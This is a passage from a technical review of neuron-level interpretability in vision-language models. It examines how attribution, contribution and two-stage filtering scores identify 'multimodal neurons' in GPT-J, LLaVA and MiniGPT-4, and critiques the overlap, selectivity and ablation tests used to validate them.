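**Curvature.** The slope at the current value may not hold all the way to zero. It matters here whether Z is the neuron's value before or after GELU. The 2023 paper describes Z as the "pre-activation output", which suggests the value before. Since GELU(0) is 0, zeroing the neuron has the same effect either way, but the estimates differ. With the value after GELU, the neuron's own curve adds no error. With the value before GELU, it does:

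| Z before GELU | Activation actually lost | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.04 |

The error is small for neurons that fire strongly but around a quarter for those that fire weakly, and for some negative values the sign is wrong. In all cases, the signal also passes through the activation functions of later neurons, the softmax in the attention heads and the normalisation steps.

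Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that inspired the score, reduces this error by averaging the slope at several points between zero and the current value. If only one neuron varies, the average approaches the exact loss as more points are used. But that would require separate runs for each neuron, which the single backward pass is meant to avoid.

*AtP* (2024), a paper on locating the components behind a language model's behaviour, describes two ways first-order estimates can miss important components. One is saturation, which occurs when a value is on a flat part of a curve, as when an attention weight is already close to 1. Suppose an attention head at the caption position divides its attention between two patches, with a weight of 0.99 on the first. Before the softmax, the first patch's attention score is about 4.6 points higher than the second's. If a neuron at the first patch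 provides 4 of those points, removing it would cut the weight to about 0.64, a drop of 0.35. But the slope is only 0.0099 per point, so the estimated drop is 0.04. The neuron may be the main reason the head attends to that patch and still have a low estimated effect.

The other way involves effects that partly cancel. A neuron can raise a logit directly and lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is +0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% would reduce the total to +0.01, making the neuron look a tenth as important.

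The scores can mislead when neurons compensate for each other. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to a quantity that a later step caps at 1. Removing either one has no effect, so its score of zero is correct, but removing both would take away the whole signal. Zeroing neurons one at a time would not reveal this joint effect either. The estimate can also be too high if a backup neuron starts to fire only when the original signal has almost disappeared, because the slope at the current value does not include the backup.

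This last problem is a reason to score neurons in groups. In *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute outputs to several neurons together using fuzzy sets, whose members can belong partially. They report that adjusting the neurons' activations based on these sets improves answers to questions about images.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) points out that earlier work had identified individual failures but gave no general account of when the estimates are reliable. It proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for changes in the slope as well as the slope itself. It also cites evidence that patching effects are often close to linear, so these failures may not be typical. For GPT-J, researchers checked the shortlist by removing the top-scoring neurons together and measuring how much less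 likely the target word became. This check can show that the shortlist contains important neurons, but not that it contains all of them.

### A score without gradients

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes the other common approach, which is to project a neuron's output into the model's output vocabulary. Pan, Cao and colleagues did this in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023; final version in Findings of ACL 2024). They score neurons at the last position, where the model predicts the next word, rather than at the image patches.

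It follows from the sum that makes up the residual stream. With x for the input embedding at the last position, and each MLP output written as a sum over neurons of activation A times output weights v, the final stream there is:

h = x + Σ attention outputs + Σ A · v

The last sum runs over every neuron in every layer. Leaving out the final normalising step, the logit of target word c is the dot product of h with that word's row of the unembedding, w_c:

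y = w_c · x + Σ w_c · (attention outputs) + Σ A (w_c · v)

Each neuron therefore has its own term in the logit, and that term is its contribution score:

s = A (w_c · v)

A neuron gets a high score if it fires at the last position and its output weights point towards the target word. Calculating the score takes a forward pass and some matrix multiplication, but no gradients.

The formula has the same structure as the attribution score, which is A (v · d) when Z is the activation after GELU. The gradient d covers every route from the neuron to the logit, including those through later attention heads and neurons, while the row w_c covers only the direct route. At the last position after the last layer, there are no other routes, so d and w_c are the same apart from the normalising step, but they can differ more the further back a neuron is.

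Disturbing the selected neurons and measuring how the caption changes would be a fairer way to compare the two scores than checking how well the words those neurons promote fit the caption. The word check would favour the contribution score whether or not its neurons matter more, because that score already selects neurons by the words they promote. Its factor w_c · v is large only if a neuron's output weights favour the target word, so reading those weights through the same unembedding is almost certain to produce the target word or something similar. The attribution score does not include this factor, so a neuron can score highly while promoting words unrelated to the target, as some in the GPT-J list do. When neurons chosen by the attribution score promote fitting words, that is therefore a finding rather than a result of how they were selected.

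### Filtering with an edited photograph

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, made a comparison of that kind and added a method of their own. They used MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2 7B as its language model. MiniGPT-4's published design keeps the language model frozen, although Sato and Takagi do not mention whether this was true of the copy they used. For a photograph of a bear, the method works as follows:

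1. Use inpainting, which fills in part of an image from its surroundings, to remove the bear. Keep the pair of images only if the caption mentions a bear before the edit and not after it.
2. Run both images through the model and subtract the activations at the image positions. Keep each neuron whose activation is higher with the bear by more than a set threshold at one or more positions.
3. For the remaining neurons, multiply the activation by the gradient of the logit of "bear". Keep those above a second threshold at one or more positions.

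The last step uses the same product as the 2023 score, with the value taken after the activation function. The subtraction makes the comparison more specific to the object. A neuron that fires on any outdoor photograph might raise the logit of "bear" and get a high attribution score, but it would fire about as strongly without the bear, so the difference would be small.

The researchers applied the method to three photographs of each of 30 kinds of object. They then added random noise to the selected neurons at all image positions and generated new captions. Suppression is the share of images containing the target object whose captions no longer mentioned it. Retention is the share of other images whose captions still mentioned their own object. For each of the two older methods, the researchers used the same number of top-ranked neurons as their own method had selected.

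| Method | Suppression | Retention | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | .7459 | .3742 | .5600 |
| Contribution score | .3723 | .7350 | .5537 |
| Two-stage filtering | .7714 | .6957 | .7335 |

Some of the suppression achieved with neurons chosen by the attribution score comes from breaking the model altogether. When noise was added to the "bear" neurons, one caption became a long string of the letter R, which counts as successful suppression because it does not mention a bear. At the highest noise level, these neurons had a suppression of .92 and a retention of zero. One caption for "bed" had the opposite result. It repeated "Bed Bath and" until it ran out of space, so it still contained the word.

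The test is unfair to the contribution score. Pan and colleagues designed the score for the last position, but Sato and Takagi averaged it over the image positions. Most of the neurons it selected were in the final layer, where noise at an image position cannot affect the caption because no later attention layer carries the noise to the caption's words. Low suppression and high retention are therefore to be expected.

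The comparison with the attribution score is more informative, but Sato and Takagi set their thresholds by hand for each sample. In their listed examples, the activation threshold ranges from 0.8 to 2.5 and the gradient threshold from 0 to 0.002. The test also included the images used to choose the neurons, so some of the advantage may come from thresholds that suited those images. Averaging the attribution score over all positions could also have hurt it, because a neuron that responds strongly to a small object at a few patches would get a low average. Sato and Takagi's method requires a neuron to pass each threshold at only one position. Still, comparing two nearly identical images plausibly helps to exclude neurons that support captioning in general.

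### Why the methods find different layers

In GPT-J, most neurons with high attribution scores are between layers 5 and 10. Of the 140 entries for the seven images in the supplement, 106 are in those layers, six are in earlier layers and 28 are in later ones, with none beyond layer 20. Schwettmann and colleagues' main example, a horse neuron (unit 2019 of layer 14), is outside this range. Pan and colleagues' score mostly selects neurons in late layers.

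The attribution score concerns neurons at the patch positions, whose output can affect the caption only if attention in a later layer moves it to the position where GPT-J predicts the word. The scores in the last layer are therefore exactly zero. Just below it, few chances remain to move the signal, and the caption position may already contain the relevant image information. Neurons in layers 5 to 10 have most of the network after them, so their output can affect the logit through many attention heads and other neurons, and the score counts all those routes. It is less clear why the first few layers have so few high scores. Perhaps their neurons do not yet separate the kinds of content that determine the noun.

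The contribution score counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Late layers are close to the unembedding, so neurons there can write directly towards the rows for particular words. An earlier neuron's output may not point towards any word's row, but a later layer may convert it into support for "horse". The score gives such a neuron little or no credit, even if the caption depends on it.

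Sato and Takagi's experiment supports this explanation because they applied all the methods to the same model. The attribution score again favoured early layers and the contribution score favoured the final layer, so the difference does not come from comparing GPT-J with newer models. It also does not come only from looking at different image positions, because they averaged both scores over the same ones. Counting direct rather than total effects is enough to shift the selection to neurons at the end of the network.

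The two-stage filter mostly selected neurons in the middle and later layers. A bicycle neuron in layer 21 of 32 promotes "cycle" and the word fragments "bi" and "cy". The activation threshold may partly explain the bias towards later layers. It is a fixed minimum difference in activation, so if activations are generally larger in later layers, it will favour neurons there regardless of how much they matter. Dividing each difference by the neuron's usual variation would show how much of the bias remains.

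The early and late neurons may therefore belong to the same process. A neuron in layer 7 could respond to an animal at a patch, attention could carry its output to the caption position, and a neuron in a late layer could then make a particular word more likely. Tracing such a process would require scoring patch positions and caption positions separately in the same model. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) separates the projected image tokens from the text that follows, but it applies first-order estimates to whole layers and attention heads rather than to individual neurons. It also takes absolute values before averaging over tokens, so a component with a large effect scores high even if it makes the word less likely.

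## What a neuron writes and what makes it fire

The attribution score gives a shortlist of neurons, but calling one a horse neuron requires separate evidence about which words it promotes and what makes it fire. Its output weights are easier to examine because they are the same for every input, so reading them doesn't require running an image through the model.

### Reading the output weights

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) proposed, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, that an MLP layer works like a lookup table with soft matches. Each neuron's input weights are a key, a pattern that the layer compares with the residual stream. Its output weights are the value that the layer returns to the extent that the pattern matches. (Attention also has "keys" and "values", but those are different things.) An ordinary table returns one entry, while an MLP layer returns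 the sum of all its values, each multiplied by the activation A of its neuron:

m = A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + … + A₁₆₃₈₄v₁₆₃₈₄

Each value v has 4,096 numbers, like the stream itself, so it is possible to multiply it by the unembedding W as though it were the final stream:

u = W v

The result u has one number for each token in the vocabulary. Schwettmann and colleagues took the ten tokens with the highest numbers as the words that the neuron promotes. Here is a toy example in which the stream has two numbers and the neuron's output weights are (2, 1):

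| Word | Row of the unembedding | Entry in u | Added to the logit at activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | (1.0, 1.0) | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| pony | (0.9, 0.7) | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| boat | (−0.5, 1.0) | 0 | 0 |
| tax | (−1.0, −0.5) | −2.5 | −7.5 |

This neuron promotes "horse" and "pony" and demotes "tax". A stronger activation scales all the additions but keeps their order, so the list of promoted words does not depend on the image. The published lists contain only the top of the ranking, so they would not show whether a neuron mattered mainly because it suppressed certain words.

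Any vector, even a random one, has ten highest-scoring tokens, so a list is evidence only if its words are related. Even then, the ten tokens are not independent evidence. The rows for "river", "rivers" and "River", for example, are probably similar, so a vector that points towards one will tend to point towards the others.

### Readable and unreadable lists

These are some of the units with high attribution scores in the 2023 paper, with the first few tokens from each list:

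| Unit | Tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|
| Layer 14, unit 2019 | horses, racing, ponies, ridden |
| Layer 12, unit 9058 | swimming, Swim, swim, fishes, water |
| Layer 17, unit 10507 | rivers, river, lake, lakes, River |
| Layer 8, unit 13681 | sandwiches, foods, salad, sauce, pizza |
| Layer 10, unit 927 | onds, rog, lys, arrow, ond |
| Layer 10, unit 4819 | the character 田, parts of other characters, quotation marks, Marketable |
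| Layer 9, unit 15864 | lihood, a code-comment marker, Advertisements, quotation marks |

The last three units each rank highly for several of the supplement's seven images. Unit 15864 does so for most of them, and the other two are in the top 20 for three each. Unit 927 has the highest score for one image. These units affect the caption's noun, at least according to the attribution score, but nothing in their lists explains how.

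Schwettmann and colleagues therefore kept a neuron only if at least seven of its ten tokens were English dictionary words of three letters or more. About half of the neurons with high attribution scores passed this readability filter.

The filter is loose. In the supplement's example of tokens near random vectors, somewhat more than half are English words. If GPT-J's vocabulary has a similar proportion, a set of ten unrelated tokens would pass between a sixth and a quarter of the time. Some units in the lists promote ordinary words with no obvious theme, such as "mix", "critically", "gulf" and "mechanically" for unit 3561 of layer 9. So "interpretable" in the 2023 paper means only that the tokens are words, not that they share a theme.

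The filter can also reject neurons that have a clear meaning. Pan and colleagues decoded a unit in the vision-language model LLaVA whose first five tokens are "church", "Church", "churches", "Kirche" and "Kirchen". A unit in another model also promotes the beginning of the Russian word for church. Checking against an English dictionary would count the German and Russian tokens against these neurons, although they are good evidence that the neurons concern churches rather than just one spelling of the word.

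### Do the words fit the picture?

Schwettmann and colleagues tested this on 1,000 COCO images. For each image, they took the 100 neurons with the highest attribution scores for the first noun of the caption and removed those that failed the filter. They compared each remaining neuron's list of ten tokens with the image, using CLIPScore, and with the human captions, using BERTScore. For the baseline, they shuffled the pairings so that each image was matched with neurons found for other images.

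| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons paired with random images | 21.74 | .3627 |
| Neurons paired with their own image | 23.43 | .3848 |
| GPT-J's caption | 23.62 | .5251 |

The neurons' words fit their own image better than a random one on both measures. This result is meaningful because the attribution score does not depend on which words a neuron promotes. The shuffled baseline is also demanding, because it uses readable word lists from the same model. Many COCO photographs contain people, streets or food, so some neurons will fit the wrong image too.

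The paper's claim that the neurons are competitive with captions on CLIPScore is less impressive than it sounds. The neurons' figures come from the best-scoring neuron for each image. A filter removes half of the 100 candidates, so this is usually the best of about 50 lists, whereas GPT-J gets only one caption. The captions from GPT-J with BEIT are also often wrong. In the paper's other test, five nouns taken from the human captions scored 27.89 and .4470. On both measures, the neurons close only a little over a quarter of the gap between the shuffled baseline and those nouns. This comparison is rough, since the nouns were not picked as the best of 50 lists and the list lengths differ.

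Pan and colleagues also compared decoded tokens with the nouns in captions. On LLaVA, neurons chosen by their contribution score had a BERTScore of .794, compared with .652 for neurons chosen by the attribution score. But the contribution score selects neurons partly by the words they promote, so its neurons would almost always score higher in this comparison. BERTScore also gives odd results on lists of tokens. A baseline that took the most active neurons scored .236 on LLaVA and .626 on another model, InstructBLIP, although neither set of lists had much to do with the images. The LLaVA lists include line breaks and an empty string, which may explain their low score.

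### Why early layers are harder to read

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix captures only its direct effect on the logits. A neuron in layer 5 has more than 20 layers after it, and if it raises the logit for "horse" mainly through those layers, its list of top tokens may contain no words about horses.

Schwettmann and colleagues assume that the unembedding can turn a vector from any layer into words, which they call a simplification. The assumption matters a lot because most of the neurons they found are in layers 5 to 10.

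The ten listed tokens may also differ from what the neuron promotes in the caption, because the attention head that carries the neuron's output from a patch to the caption position multiplies it by the head's own matrices. If the head roughly copies the vector, the neuron still promotes "horses" there, but if the head changes the vector's direction, the neuron may promote something else. Strictly speaking, the ten tokens are those the neuron would promote if GPT-J were predicting the next token at the patch's position.

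Surprisingly many early neurons still have coherent lists. In layer 5, unit 4923 promotes "birds", "cages", "species", "breeding" and "insects", and unit 6930 promotes "rivers", "waters" and "waterways". Lists like these would almost never occur if layer 5 wrote in a format unrelated to the unembedding. The supplement includes only six units from below layer 5. The two in layer 4 promote words with a common theme, such as "embryos", "chicken", "meat" and "cows", but the four in layers 1 and 2 do not. This fits the idea that decoding fails in the first layers, but six units are too few to establish it, and the lists for some units in layers 18 and 20 are just as unreadable.

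A coherent list is therefore decent evidence of what an early neuron does, but an incoherent list is poor evidence that the neuron has no meaning. Ranking words by a neuron's total effect could reduce this problem. Taking the dot product of the neuron's output weights with the attribution score's gradient d, for many candidate words, would include effects that pass through later layers. But this would require a backward pass for every word, and the result would hold for only one image.

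### Where in the picture a neuron fires

To see what activates a neuron, Schwettmann and colleagues recorded its activation at each of the 196 patches and arranged the values in a 14 by 14 grid. They enlarged the grid to the image's size, 224 by 224 pixels, using bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. Then they applied a threshold to get a mask of the pixels with the highest activations.

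COCO provides outlines of objects that people have drawn by hand. The researchers compared each mask M with the outlined area S by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = |M ∩ S| / |M ∪ S|

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the two areas match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. On images with a single annotated object, the selected neurons had a higher average IoU than random neurons from the same layers in all 12 object categories.

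The supplement gives values for individual units on eight images. These come from three of them:

| Image | Unit | Tokens it promotes | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108864 | Layer 7, unit 3273 | ride, riders, rides | .53 |
| 108864 | Layer 6, unit 11916 | herd, loads, racing, herds, horses | .52 |
| 108864 | Layer 14, unit 2019 | horses, racing, ponies | .36 |
| 108864 | Layer 9, unit 5970 | construct, performance, global | .32 |
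| 438269 | Layer 7, unit 12134 | aircraft, flight, airplanes | .26 |
| 438269 | Layer 7, unit 5875 | larvae, insects, mosquitoes | .24 |
| 438269 | Layer 5, unit 4923 | birds, cages, species | .23 |
| 430973 | Layer 8, unit 13681 | sandwiches, foods, salad | .45 |
| 430973 | Layer 11, unit 14710 | Search, Follow, Early | .41 |

The paper's main example, the horse neuron, follows the object's outline less closely than two units with vaguer lists of promoted words. In the last image, a unit that promotes words from website menus matches the object almost as well as the food unit does. Good overlap shows that a neuron responds to the object's area, but not that it responds to the kind of object, since a neuron that fired on anything standing out from the background would also overlap well.

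### How the threshold limits the overlap

The paper sets the threshold at the "0.95 percentile", which must mean the 95th percentile. A literal 0.95 percentile would remove less than 1% of the pixels, so the mask would cover nearly the whole image and all neurons would have almost the same IoU on a given image. In one of the examples, however, the IoUs range from .08 to .56. Pan and colleagues, who use the same method, also describe the threshold as the 95th percentile.

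The supplement does not specify whether the percentile applies to each image separately or to all images together, and this makes a large difference. If it applies to each image, the mask always covers 5% of the picture, or about ten of the 196 patches. Let s be the share of the picture that the object covers. The best possible IoU occurs when the smaller area lies entirely inside the larger:

maximum IoU = min(0.05, s) / max(0.05, s)

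On average, a randomly placed mask would have a fraction s of its area on the object, which gives an IoU of roughly 0.05s / (0.05 + s − 0.05s).

| Share of the picture covered by the object | Maximum IoU | Approximate IoU of a random mask |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | .03 |
| 10% | .50 | .03 |
| 20% | .25 | .04 |
| 40% | .13 | .05 |

On this reading, an IoU of .16 could be either poor or higher than should be possible, depending on the object's size. The highest value for any single unit in the supplement is .68, which would require an object covering between 3.4% and 7.4% of the picture. COCO has many objects that small, so the reading is possible.

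The other possibility is that each neuron has one threshold, set over many images, as in *Network Dissection* (2017), which the 2023 paper cites for its overlap test. A mask could then cover most of one image and none of another, so the limit in the table would no longer apply. The IoU would also depend on whether the neuron fires strongly on the image at all, making it a somewhat better test of what the neuron responds to.

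Values for different images are hard to compare. The comparison with random neurons from the same layers is more reliable because it uses the same objects and threshold for both groups. It also accounts for photographers' tendency to put their subject in the middle. A neuron that always fired near the centre would overlap with many objects, but random neurons could have that advantage too.

### Selectivity for kinds of image

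Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might only find neurons that are highly active on all images. They tested this with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes:

1. Choose ten diverse classes and 200 random training images from each.
2. For each image, find the 100 units with the highest attribution scores and keep the readable ones.
3. For each class, choose the 20 units that appear for the most images.
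4. Measure the average activation of these units over all patches of the validation images, which played no part in choosing them, for each of the ten classes.
5. Divide by the highest average that the units reach on any class.

The units were most active on the class the researchers had chosen them for. This is partly a result of the selection, since the attribution score favours units that are active on the training images. But the validation images were new, and the units would not have been most active on their own class there if they were equally active on everything.

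This is still an easy test. With ten diverse classes, it may show that a unit prefers animals to vehicles, but not that it prefers horses to zebras. The values are also divided by the highest average, so the units' own class gets a 1 even if another class gets 0.9. And because the figures are averages over 20 units, some individual units could have no preference.

The readability filter is a more serious problem because it removes the units most likely to respond to images in general, such as unit 15864 of layer 9, which scores highly on many pictures and promotes word fragments. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that their procedure does not extract units that respond to images in general, but they drew this conclusion after filtering, so it holds at most for the readable half.

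### Shuffled patches and repeated neurons

Pan and colleagues tested three newer models, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, on 1,000 captioned photographs from Flickr. InstructBLIP's language model was frozen, like GPT-J, while training also changed the language models in the other two. The researchers chose neurons by their contribution score at the last position.

Pan and colleagues first looked at where these neurons fire in the image. In one example, LLaVA described a man in a yellow hat, and the neurons chosen for "hat" were most active on the patches showing the hat. The score used to choose neurons ignores activations at the patches, so the location is an independent finding. The researchers could map activations this way only for LLaVA, because the other models' image vectors do not form a square grid. They present the maps as examples, without overlap scores.

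They then shuffled the image vectors and found the top neurons again. The score is the fraction of neurons that stay in the top k:

r = |S ∩ S′| / |S|

S is the set of top neurons before shuffling and S′ is the set afterwards. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) conclude from this test that the neurons are invariant to position. That description is misleading, because the test doesn't move anything within the picture. They explain in *MM Neurons*, their code repository, that the shuffle changes the order of the image tokens that the language model receives. By then the encoder has processed the intact picture, so each token can still carry information about its original location and surroundings.

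Pan and colleagues also tested whether the same neurons rank highly for different images. They took five images whose captions share a noun, found the top 100 neurons for each, and counted the neurons that appeared in all five sets. LLaVA's language model has over half a million neurons, so the chance that five random sets of 100 would share even one is less than one in a trillion.

But the contribution score makes some repetition of top neurons across images inevitable. It multiplies a neuron's activation, which depends on the image, by w · v (how strongly the neuron's output weights promote the noun), which is the same in every image for a given noun. Neurons with a large w · v therefore have an advantage in every image. This affects the shuffling test too, because Pan and colleagues compared neurons only for nouns that remained in the caption after the shuffle. A better baseline would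 be to score neurons for "church" on images without a church. If many of the same neurons still ranked highest, their repetition would be weak evidence that they respond to what the image shows.

### A specificity test that any neuron would pass

Pan and colleagues also measured specificity. They took the top neuron for each image and averaged its contribution scores for a set of related tokens, and then for a set of random tokens. These are the results with ten tokens in each set:

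| Model | Related tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.333 | 0.014 |
| InstructBLIP | 1.774 | 0.008 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 1.295 | 0.003 |

On LLaVA, the difference is a factor of about 170. But Pan and colleagues define a neuron's related tokens as those with the highest probability for that neuron. Within one image, the neuron's activation is the same for every token, so tokens differ only in w · v. The test therefore compares the ten largest values of w · v with ten random ones.

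Even a neuron with random output weights would pass this test. LLaVA's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. In that many random draws from a bell curve, the ten largest average around 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, while ten picked at random average about zero. The factor of 170 is so large mostly because the random average happens to be close to zero. It also can't show whether a neuron fires only for certain images, because both columns include the same activation.

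The same table does contain a better sign of specificity. With one related token instead of ten, LLaVA's average is 3.549, so it falls by about a third between the top token and the average of the top ten. In the bell-curve example, it would fall by only about an eighth. The neurons' output weights therefore seem to single out a few tokens more sharply than random weights would. (The table also has results for 50 tokens, but in every row they are a fifth of the results for ten, as though the calculation had added up ten scores and divided by 50.)

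### How specific the neurons are

Few of the neurons found in GPT-J stand for a single kind of object. Most of the readable ones promote a group of related words, and these groups vary a lot in size. Unit 10507 of layer 17 promotes words about rivers and lakes. Unit 6589 of layer 5 promotes "vehicles", "motorcycles", "aircraft" and "tyres". Unit 14355 of layer 10 has a more abstract theme, things that lead somewhere, and promotes "roads", "paths", "flows", "routes" and "streams".

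Neurons with different neighbourhoods also respond to the same part of an image. Neurons for animals, aircraft and boats all had high scores at one patch, and in the table of overlaps, neurons for aircraft, insects and birds respond to much the same area of another picture. BEIT transmits exact categories poorly, so GPT-J may often be unable to distinguish a bird from a plane when either is a small shape in the sky.

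Neurons can also support a word by responding to other parts of the scene. Pan and colleagues computed attribution scores for the word "church" in mPLUG-Owl2, using a picture of a church in the snow. Of the top three neurons, one promotes "church" and another promotes "snow", "ice" and "winter". The second neuron's high score for "church" does not mean it detects churches, though it may well be a good snow detector.

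Some neurons seem to serve several unrelated purposes. Unit 4574 of layer 7 promotes "plants", "roof", "compost" and "wastewater", which mixes gardens with buildings and perhaps treatment plants. Unit 4109 of layer 12 promotes "Lakes", "Hof", "Kass", "Cotton" and "Council", which have no evident connection. Reusing neurons would make sense, because a model has far fewer of them than there are things to write about. But a list of output words can show only part of this reuse, because a neuron has a single set of output weights and adds the same vector whatever makes it fire. If unit 2019 of layer 14 also fired on bicycles, it would still promote "horses" and "ponies", and its list would be the same.

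Looking at the images with the highest activations doesn't settle this either. They are the clearest cases by design, and weaker activations on other images may be far more common and also affect the caption. Finding out how specific the horse neuron is would require its activations on a large set of images with and without horses, including images of zebras, cows and bicycles. These would show how often it fires on images of horses, and what fraction of all the images it fires on contain one. The ImageNet test comes closest, but it reports averages for groups of 20 units.

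A caption can still be more specific than any of the neurons behind it. On image 108864, one unit promotes riding, another herds and racing, and another horses and ponies. "Horse" fits all of these, so every unit can support it, while only some support "herd" or "racing". Combining units also improves the overlap on this image. The best single unit in the supplement's example has an IoU of .53, but the mask averaged over all the top units reaches .68. In the other seven images, the average does about as well as the best unit or slightly worse.

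## How removing the neurons changes the caption

A neuron that fires at a patch can affect the caption only if later attention layers carry its output to a position where GPT-J predicts a caption word. For example, in the caption "a dog with a cat", GPT-J predicts "dog" at the position of the first "a", which follows the image prompt and the words "A picture of". Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether this happens by ablating neurons (setting their activations to zero) and checking whether the caption changed.

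### From a patch to a caption word

At the caption position, a single attention head adds this to the stream:

Σ α_p M LN(h_p)

The sum runs over all positions p up to the current one. Here h_p is the stream at position p, α_p is the head's attention weight for that position, M is a matrix belonging to the head, and LN is the normalising step. The weights add up to 1, so a head that spread its attention evenly over 200 positions would give each one a weight of 0.005, and only half a percent of a neuron's contribution at one patch would get through. This dilution may partly explain why attribution scores are so small.

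Researchers can use attention knockout to test which transfers matter. They set a head's score for a pair of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to LLaVA 1.5 with 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" Each answer began with "It is a", so that the next word should name the object. The table shows how much of the model's performance remained, with 1.00 meaning no effect.

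| Blocked attention | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the object's patches and their neighbours to the last position | 1.00 | .99 | .90 | .82 | .89 | .67 |
| From all other patches to the last position | .88 | 1.00 | .97 | .96 | .98 | .82 |
| From all other patches to the last row of patches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The direct route from the object matters most in layers 15 to 24, but LLaVA kept two-thirds of its performance even with that route blocked in every layer. When Neo and colleagues instead replaced the object's patches with an average image vector at the input, 87% of the correct answers became wrong. Replacing 40 random patches had no effect. The information therefore starts at the object's patches, but much of it seems to reach the answer through other positions. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in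 Vision-Language Models* (2026) made the same kind of replacement in three models and also found that the models depend on the object's patches, both to name an object and to locate it.

Image information probably passes through the positions of the question's words on its way to the output. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used knockout on four LLaVA models. General information about the whole image moved to the question's positions in the lower layers, and information about the relevant objects followed in the middle layers. The combined result moved to the last position in the higher layers. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) is consistent with this. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the information about the answer that only the image provides declines through the layers, while the information that only the text provides rises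 sharply in the late layers.

*What's in the Image?* (2024) reports that a quarter of the layers are enough for the transfer in InternVL2 and half in LLaVA-1.5, and that the middle layers are especially important.

In all the models in these studies, training on images had also changed the language model, so its attention heads may have learned to retrieve visual information. GPT-J's heads learned only from text, so the projection had to produce vectors they could already use. GPT-J was also given no question, so the information could collect only in later patches, the three words of the prompt and any caption words already written. Schwettmann and colleagues did not trace the route through GPT-J's attention layers, so their ablation can show that neurons affect the caption but not how the effect reaches it.

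### Removing up to 6,400 neurons

For each image in the COCO validation set, the researchers ranked GPT-J's neurons by their attribution scores for the caption's first noun. They then set the activations of the top 50 to zero, and doubled the number of neurons each time up to 6,400. At each step they measured the probability of the original noun and had GPT-J write a new caption. They repeated this with only the readable neurons, and with random neurons from the same layers.

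Removing the top 6,400 neurons lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average. Removing the same number of random neurons left it largely unchanged. These are the captions for two of the eight images in the supplement:

| Neurons removed | Dog image, all top neurons | Dog image, readable neurons only | Horse image, all top neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a dog with a cat | a dog with a cat | a man and his horse |
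| 50 | a dog and a cat | a dog and a cat | a man and his horse |
| 100 | a lion and a zebra | a dog and cat | the soldiers on the road |
| 200 | a dog and a cat | a dog and a cat | the soldiers on the road |
| 400 | a lion and a lioness | a dog and a cat | the soldiers |
| 800 | a tiger and a tiger | a lion and a zebra | the soldiers |
| 1,600 | a tiger and a tiger | a lion and a zebra | the soldiers |
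| 3,200 | a tiger | a tiger and a tiger | the soldiers |
| 6,400 | a tiger | a tiger in the jungle | the soldiers |

With random neurons removed, both captions stayed the same throughout.

The dog disappears from the caption when 100 neurons are removed and comes back when 200 are removed, although the 200 include the first 100. This can happen because GPT-J always writes the word with the highest score. If "dog" and "lion" have nearly equal scores, removing more neurons can lower the score of "lion" more than that of "dog", which can put "dog" ahead again. The probability of "dog" might change fairly smoothly while the caption switches back and forth.

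All the captions for this image still name animals, even after 6,400 neurons are removed. GPT-J lost the word "dog" but apparently kept the information that the picture shows an animal. The ranking alone doesn't explain this, because a neuron that supported every animal equally could rank as high as one that separated "dog" from other animals. Enough support for animals in general must have remained elsewhere in the network.

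For the horse image, the researchers ranked neurons by their effect on "man", the first noun in the caption, not on "horse". The word "horse" may have disappeared only because the new caption began differently, so this example is not evidence that removing horse neurons removes "horse" from a caption.

Removing the top 50 neurons did not change the first noun in the caption for any of the eight images. The noun first changed at 100 neurons in two images, at 200 in one, at 400 in two, at 1,600 in one and at 3,200 in two. Removing random neurons changed none of the first nouns, and the only real change was that "the facade of the cathedral" became "the facade" at 6,400 neurons.

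### How many neurons support a word

The 6,400 neurons are 1.4% of all the MLP neurons in GPT-J. If they are distributed across layers like the neurons in the published top-20 lists, about three-quarters are in layers 5 to 10, the layers that matter most, and the ablation removes roughly 5% of the neurons there.

The attribution scores suggest how many neurons it should take to cause such a drop. Suppose a word has probability p, and ablation reduces it to 0.2p. The word's log-odds, which fall by the same amount as its logit if the other logits stay the same, then drop by:

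ln [5(1 − 0.2p) / (1 − p)]

The logit drop is 1.6 for a word that started with a very low probability and 2.2 for one that started at 50%. Removing a neuron with a score of 0.005 should lower the logit by about 0.005, so it would take 320 to 440 such neurons to produce the drop. For the image with the highest published score, the top 20 scores add up to 0.155, about a tenth of the 1.6 drop. Scores get smaller further down the ranking, so the true number of neurons is probably higher than 320 to 440. If all 6,400 neurons contributed equally to the drop, each would contribute only 0.00025 to 0.00034.

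This estimate is rough because the published scores are for single patches and the effects may not be additive. But the captions support it, since the first noun never changed when fewer than 100 of the top neurons were removed. The word "dog" does not appear to depend on a single neuron in GPT-J, or even on a handful.

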